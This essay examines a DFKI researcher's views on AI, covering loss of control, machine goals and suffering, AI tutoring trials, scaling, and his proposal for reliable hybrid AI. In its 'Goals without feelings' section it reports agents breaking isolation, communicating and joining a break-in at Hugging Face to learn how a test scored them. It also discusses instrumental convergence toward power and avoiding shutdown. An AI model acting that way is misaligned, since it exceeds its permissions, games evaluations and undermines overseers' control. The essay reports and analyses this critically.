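Karger's essays do not examine this case for loss of control in any detail. In 2025 and 2026 he cites the international AI safety report of May 2024, but only on whether more data and computing power will keep improving AI, although the report also has a section on loss of control. DFKI's chief executive, Antonio Krüger, represented the German government among the 96 experts who worked on the final version, according to idw's *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris*. *Der Denkfehler der schützenden Gegenmacht* (Fersen, 2026) summarises the 2026 edition as saying that current systems lacked the abilities for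 a comprehensive loss of control but were making progress on some of them. Karger therefore had access to a sober version of the argument and could have answered it.

### Goals without feelings

In 2020 Karger listed greed for power, wishes and "goals of their own" among the things machines lack, and in 2026 he called AI "intention-free". He seems to think something without feelings cannot have goals of its own.

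The word "goal" can mean a desire that someone feels, or a result that a system steers towards, changing course when something blocks the way. A chess program has no ambition but still steers towards checkmate. Its programmers chose that goal, so in one sense it isn't the program's own. But they didn't tell it to trap a particular bishop on move 20. The program computed that intermediate goal because trapping the bishop helps it win.

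Outside chess, some intermediate goals are useful for almost any task, such as getting more computing power, gaining wider access and not being switched off. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. A system could thus seek power without any greed for it, and its behaviour may need restraining even if it has no drives. This makes Freud's remark less reassuring than Karger suggests.

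In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation began communicating, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for the evaluation organisation METR. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how a test scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

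This finding doesn't imply that the agents felt anything, so Karger can keep his view of machine feeling, but he can no longer treat the absence of feeling as a reason for calm. He can reasonably reply that the incident shows why rules must come from outside and why people must answer for what machines do. OpenAI built and ran the agents, and punishing them instead of the company would make no sense.

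According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. Investigators would ask which "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. They can use that word without believing that the system feels anything, but they could not do this work if they assumed it had no goals. Rules for companies also help only if the companies can make their systems follow them, which OpenAI had failed to do here.

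### Suffering and rights

Karger is certain that machines do not suffer. In 2020 he wrote that people need not look after the welfare of machines as they do that of animals. He allowed that trees may have a secret life, but said that machines do not live. In his view, destroying a machine would waste resources, and its owner might grieve, but that grief would not mean the machine had suffered.

There is a good case for this view of today's systems. They have no body that could be in pain, as Dehaene and Naccache pointed out about Claude. A chatbot's complaints are weak evidence of pain because it learned to write them from human ones. Rights for machines could also help companies avoid blame. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" who could be liable for damage, which might let a manufacturer blame the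 robot.

Other researchers, including Butlin and his co-authors, consider the question open. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), the philosophers Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will, in the near future, be conscious or have interests because they are capable agents. They did not claim that any existing system suffers, but they asked companies to start assessing their models. Scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness, and several leading theories concern how a system processes information rather than what it is made of. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger went further in 2021 and called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He feared that if software could suffer, anyone who copied it would copy its suffering too.

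In the 2025 essay, Karger himself says that nobody knows how consciousness arises from the body, which fits badly with his certainty about machines.

The Karger slides of 2019 suggest a better approach, which is to weigh two possible errors. Overlooking real suffering would be a false negative, and caring for an unfeeling object would be a false positive. Which is worse depends on how likely suffering is and how burdensome the precautions are. Nobody needs to worry about a pocket calculator. For a language model running in millions of copies, an easy precaution might be worth taking even if suffering is very unlikely, but a ban on ever switching one off would not be.

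The claim that machines cannot suffer is also not enough to rule out legal rights for them. A German limited company such as DFKI can own property and go to court, although it feels nothing. Legislators grant companies these rights because they are useful to people. Karger could oppose legal rights for machines by arguing that they would not be useful to people, without settling whether machines can suffer.

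### A shared view at DFKI, with differences

DFKI's leaders already held much of this view. Wolfgang Wahlster, then its head, told the trade magazine Computerwoche in 2015 that claims that AI could become independent and threaten humanity were science fiction. He rejected the aim of building a "digital homunculus", the image Karger later used for strong AI.

Krüger, Wahlster's successor, says in Diplomatisches Magazin's *The AI companion* that AI pursues no goals, has no will and only simulates emotions. In June 2023 he gave an interview, which Saarland Informatics Campus announced under the title *Warum KI nicht die Menschheit auslöscht und wieso Open Source hilft* (2023), or "Why AI will not wipe out humanity and why open source helps". Asked in 2025 whether AI was killing our future, he said no and pointed to its economic potential, according to Saarland University's *KI, übernehmen Sie*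 (2025).

Karger's colleagues also leave responsibility with people. Wahlster, for example, says a doctor who follows a computer's bad advice is as liable as one who follows a misprinted dose in a textbook.

Wahlster, however, was calm largely because machines could do so little. He said their everyday intelligence had not reached even preschool level. Progress since 2015 has weakened that argument. Karger's argument from feeling has held up better because it doesn't depend on machines being weak, but it is less relevant to whether people can control them. Wahlster also wanted people to take the fears seriously, and he named technical dangers: unnoticed cyberattacks in very complex systems, programming errors and criminal misuse. Karger's essays contain no comparable list.

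Krüger is more specific about law than Karger. He wants strict regulation of face recognition in public spaces and an international ban on AI in autonomous weapons. In *Antonio Krüger*, an interview with Visser (2022), he also warned that regulation "must not stifle innovation". Karger asks for very detailed rules without discussing their drawbacks.

Of the three colleagues, Daniel Sonntag agrees most with the safety researchers. In his 2026 interview with Müller, he warns that developers are deploying increasingly capable systems faster than anyone can build safeguards. He thinks good regulation gives people time to develop security measures and tests, and he cites Russell in support. He wants to limit AI's responsibilities and have experts check its results.

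Karger, by contrast, sees constant human checking as a sign that today's AI is unreliable. He wants machines that are reliable enough to act on their own, and he calls them "objectively necessary" for the technological, demographic and cultural changes ahead. Because his plan would give machines more freedom than Sonntag's, he has a greater need to explain how people would keep control of them.

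## Which expectations does he call realistic, and what does he want built?

Karger hopes for machines that people can leave to work alone, but he does not think anyone should leave today's systems unsupervised. For now, he recommends using AI only where users can judge the output themselves. In his January 2025 essay, he applies this rule to dictation, translation and diagnostic imaging.

With dictation, the speaker has just said the sentence and can see at once whether the program has written it down correctly. Karger adds that the speaker saves time but learns nothing new from the text. Checking a translation is harder, because the user has to know both languages. A German who knows no Japanese can tell that a translated Japanese contract reads smoothly, but can't tell whether a "not" has been left out. Karger thinks generative AI is most useful where people can recognise more than they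 can produce, as with a foreign language they read better than they write.

The rule fits diagnostic imaging less well than he suggests. A radiologist can look at a spot the software marks and disagree, but can find a tumour it missed only by reading the whole scan, which saves no time. Without that full reading, the rule protects patients from false alarms much better than from misses.

Users also don't have to do the check themselves. Lean checked the Aaronson-Ambainis proof for people who could not yet follow it. Karger's rule would work about as well if it allowed any dependable check that takes less effort than doing the task.

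### Can a chatbot teach a beginner?

Karger concludes from the rule that users should not expect to learn anything new from a chatbot, which can serve as a "teacher" only for people who want to refresh what they already know. A beginner cannot tell a true answer from a plausible false one. But a beginner cannot check a textbook either, and relies on the school to have chosen a good one. Researchers can also measure whether beginners learn from AI, as several teams did in 2026.

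Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Researchers randomly assigned half of the classes in each school and year to use Gemini's tutoring mode in half of their lessons for eight weeks. The teacher set the topic, pupils worked on it with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed it. Gemini's messages were mostly guiding questions, and only 2 per cent gave the solution. At the end, the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

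Google was testing its own product, but it registered its analysis in advance and had an outside firm write and run the tests. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. The trial also can't separate the effect of Gemini from that of the pair work and discussion around it. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more. If the pattern is linear, pupils one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06, while those one standard deviation above gained about 0.45. This finding is the closest to Karger's claim, but it falls far short of showing that only people who already know the material can learn.

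Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found much smaller gains in Tennessee. For two years, randomly chosen year groups in 18 middle schools used the exercise platform Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in remedial mathematics sessions, while the others had their usual remedial lessons. The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as Khan Academy's exercises achieve without AI. The median pupil wrote to the tutor in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for a keen student but that most students don't use it that way.

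Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) report in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* that earlier studies found students did worse with generic chatbots or centrally designed AI tools. Their own trial, of 7,200 university students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics, found a gain. Instructors designed their own AI tools and were randomly assigned to introduce them either at once or a term later. Scores in supervised exams without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers compared classes and by 0.32 when they compared students. Li and colleagues think it helped that the instructors knew their own students, but the trial was too small to show which designs worked.

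Two other experiments test Karger's claim more directly. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, a US admissions test for graduate study. Both kinds of tutor worked from a list of the student's mistakes on a first test, and gains under AI and human tutors were equivalent. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students prepare for an exam with either a textbook alone or a textbook and an AI tutor. The tutor improved learning.

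Karger's claim is therefore too strong, since people do learn things from AI that they could not have judged beforehand. But in these trials, a school, course or exam determined what there was to learn, so they provide little evidence about someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine or a tax rule without a teacher's guidance.

Karger also worries about the wrong obstacle when he fears that learners will believe false answers. Pupils in Tennessee were held back because they did not ask questions. Oreopoulos and Low describe an opposite problem in an earlier experiment, where pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse in an exam without it. A version that only gave guidance avoided this harm. Prior knowledge does matter for asking questions, though. As the researcher Chung told The Hechinger Report, "Students usually don't know what they don't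 know".

### Hype and the scaling hypothesis

Karger blames advertising for much of the misplaced trust in chatbots. In the January 2026 essay he describes companies that try to outdo one another each quarter and raise "illusory hopes" among users and investors. They invite people to ask any question, then advise them in the small print to check important information. Karger concedes that the triumph is "not entirely unjustified", and he is impressed by generated films in which even the reflections in puddles are right. He has high hopes himself, and wrote in 2024 that reliable AI might help with education, energy and health and, ideally, "globalize social justice".

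Karger is most sceptical of the scaling hypothesis, which says that AI will keep improving in proportion to data and computing power until it overtakes human intelligence. If that were true, only money and resources would limit progress. He accepts that scale brought much of the progress of the past decade but doubts that it will be enough in future. In support, he quotes the interim international AI safety report of May 2024 on whether scaling would bring rapid progress or is fundamentally limited. According to the report, people who expect a limit often point to unsolved problems such as common-sense reasoning and flexible models of the world.

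That passage shows only that experts disagreed in early 2024. Karger cited it again in January 2026, although a full edition had come out a year earlier. The 2026 edition, which appeared about three weeks after his essay, calls the abilities of current systems "jagged". Leading models had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but still failed at some tasks that seem simple.

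AI has since improved at mathematics faster than the sceptics expected. In July 2025 the best score on Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in the research organisation Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* This does not prove the scaling hypothesis, because developers had changed their training methods as well as the amount of computing power. But it does show that language models were not close to their limit in mathematics in 2025.

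The score doesn't establish whether users can rely on the model. Epoch AI can mark the model's work because it knows the answers to its problems, but a user with a new question has no answer key. At 97.6 per cent, the model still gets about one problem in forty wrong, and the user can't tell which one. A calculator with that error rate would be too unreliable for working out a mortgage.

German researchers were already divided on this in August 2025, when three of them took questions from journalists in a session transcribed in Science Media Center Germany's *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (2025) ("Are language models a path to general artificial intelligence?"). Holger Hoos of RWTH Aachen was closest to Karger. He called language models very bad at logical reasoning and saw no way for scaling ever to change that. He also considered human performance too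 low a target, because specialised logic programs, which chipmakers depend on, already reason far better than teams of people.

Thilo Hagendorff of Stuttgart warned against drawing conclusions from current weaknesses when AI was so clearly improving. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, he said, but by different mechanisms. Michael Franke of Tübingen agreed that AI was improving but thought something was still missing. A small language model trained on chess games learns how the pieces move. If someone invents a new piece, a human player needs two or three examples to use it, but Franke expected the model to need almost complete retraining. Hagendorff was not sure, because larger models had already learned to pick up rules from a few examples.

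On capability, Hagendorff's advice has held up best. Fifteen months later, a system built around a language model found the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, which is hard to reconcile with Hoos's forecast. Hoos had a stronger case for wanting guarantees from logic programs, since Lean certified that proof.

### The 600-million-euro proposal

In January 2026 Karger turned his criticism into a plan for research. It runs as follows:

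1. Chatbots give answers that are only possibly correct, so users have to check every answer against other sources.
2. Users don't want to do this, because they turned to a chatbot to save themselves the effort.
3. A campaign to change their habits would have to reach about 60 million eligible voters. At ten euros each, it would cost 600 million euros, and it might fail.
4. Germany should therefore put 600 million euros into research on reliable AI, through a public-private partnership, and spend it mainly on people.
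5. Preparation would take nine months from April 2026 and the work itself two years from January 2027. By December 2028, in time for the 2029 federal election campaign, voters would have AI that gives "demonstrably correct answers".

The sum is the price of an information campaign, and Karger gives no reason why the research should cost the same. He sets a date for a breakthrough, though he says that breakthroughs are hard to plan and that nobody can quantify the necessary investment precisely. Franke, who researches hybrid systems, did not expect them to produce a major breakthrough within two or three years, although he was talking about general AI, a more ambitious goal. The research would not replace the campaign, because voters would still have to learn which system deserved their trust.

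By December 2026 the April starting date had passed, and there was no public sign that anyone had funded the plan or replied to it. If preparation began in January 2027 and everything took as long as Karger allows, the work would end in autumn 2029, after the election due early that year.

Public money does fund related research in "Reasonable AI", one of Germany's excellence clusters, whose spokesman, Kristian Kersting, also heads a research area at DFKI. In a lecture abstract, Kersting says he aims to combine intuitive learning with reflective thinking, so that AI "not only recognises but also understands".

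DFKI, Karger's employer, would be an obvious applicant for the 600 million euros he proposes. Its chief executive, Krüger, had made a similar argument in December 2023, less than three weeks before Karger's first essay. Krüger's *Making Germany AI-proof in the years to come* promoted hybrid models and called for publicly supported "moonshot" projects, which he thought needed large consortia and a longer period of work. Karger's proposal adds a budget and a deadline to Krüger's position.

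### A question on its way through a hybrid system

In the hybrid system Karger sketched in 2025, a language model interprets the question, symbolic programs do the reasoning using a knowledge graph, and the language model then words the answer. A knowledge graph stores facts as a network in which each link represents one relation, such as a person holding an office from one date to another.

Suppose a voter asks whether Angela Merkel was chancellor when the Bundestag passed the minimum wage law. The language model splits the question into two searches and a comparison. The graph supplies Merkel's term of office, from November 2005 to December 2021, and the date of the vote, July 2014. The symbolic program applies the rule that a person held an office on any day between the start and end of their term, and gets "yes". The language model turns this into a sentence. The voter can ask for the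 reasons and see the dates, the rule and the source of each entry. If the graph has no date for the vote, the program can report that it has no answer.

This would be an improvement on a chatbot that answers from its training alone, but errors could still enter. The language model may search for the day the law took effect instead of the day of the vote, or add a false detail when it writes the answer. An editor may also have entered a wrong date in the store of facts, in which case the symbolic program would reason correctly from a false premise.

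Long chains of reasoning make this worse. If a conclusion depends on ten independent facts and each is 99 per cent certain, the chance that all ten are true is only about 90 per cent. In his 2024 essay, Karger listed mixing certain and merely probable statements in one chain of reasoning as an open research question. Two years later he set a deadline for the finished product but did not say how anyone had answered that question.

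### Can AI be as dependable as a calculator?

A calculator is reliable because arithmetic has a fixed procedure that gives everyone the same result, and because the numbers the user types in are all the information it needs. It can work out the monthly payment on a mortgage exactly, but not what interest rates will be in ten years or whether the borrower will still have a job. So even in Karger's own example, people rely on the calculator for only part of the decision.

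The question about Merkel is almost as simple as arithmetic once the dates are right. If the voter next asks whether the minimum wage destroyed jobs, no similar procedure gives the answer. Economists have studied different regions and periods with different methods, and they disagree. A knowledge graph can record who found what, but no rule of logic determines how much weight a program should give each study. Karger partly allows for this, since he asks only that the output match the facts known at the time and accepts that some questions are matters of opinion.

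Chatbots have fallen well short of even that standard. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 chatbot answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers and major errors of accuracy in 20 per cent. Companies have since replaced the models, so these figures don't describe the chatbots of December 2026. But the study used the kind of question a voter asks, and answers to such questions are much harder to mark automatically than answers to mathematics problems.

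Researchers call invented but plausible statements hallucinations. In the interview with Wenke, Drechsler gives the example of a book or scientific reference that does not exist. In September 2025 Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues offered an explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model with only basic training can be expected to get at least about a fifth of all the birthdays wrong.

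Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and his colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, so developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess. The researchers propose taking points away for errors. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

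With the paper, OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models on short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything and was right 24 per cent of the time and wrong 75 per cent. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer about half of the questions and was right 22 per cent of the time and wrong 26 per cent. The newer model was slightly worse on accuracy, the usual score, but far less likely to mislead.

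This is partly good news for Karger, because it suggests that a system based on probabilities can become more reliable by learning when not to answer. Kalai and his colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate because it answers only from a calculator and a database of fixed questions and answers, and otherwise replies "I don't know." Karger's hybrid design is similar. But a machine that gives only demonstrably correct answers might have to leave many voters' questions unanswered, and Karger does not discuss how often he would accept a refusal.

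He expects a great deal from it instead. Voters are to learn from it whether a party's positions contradict one another, which a program could sometimes establish, and whether statements are "superficial, unreflective, and unsuitable for the development of the community". But voters decide in an election what is good for the community, and parties would have good reason to object if a state-funded machine answered that question for voters during the campaign.
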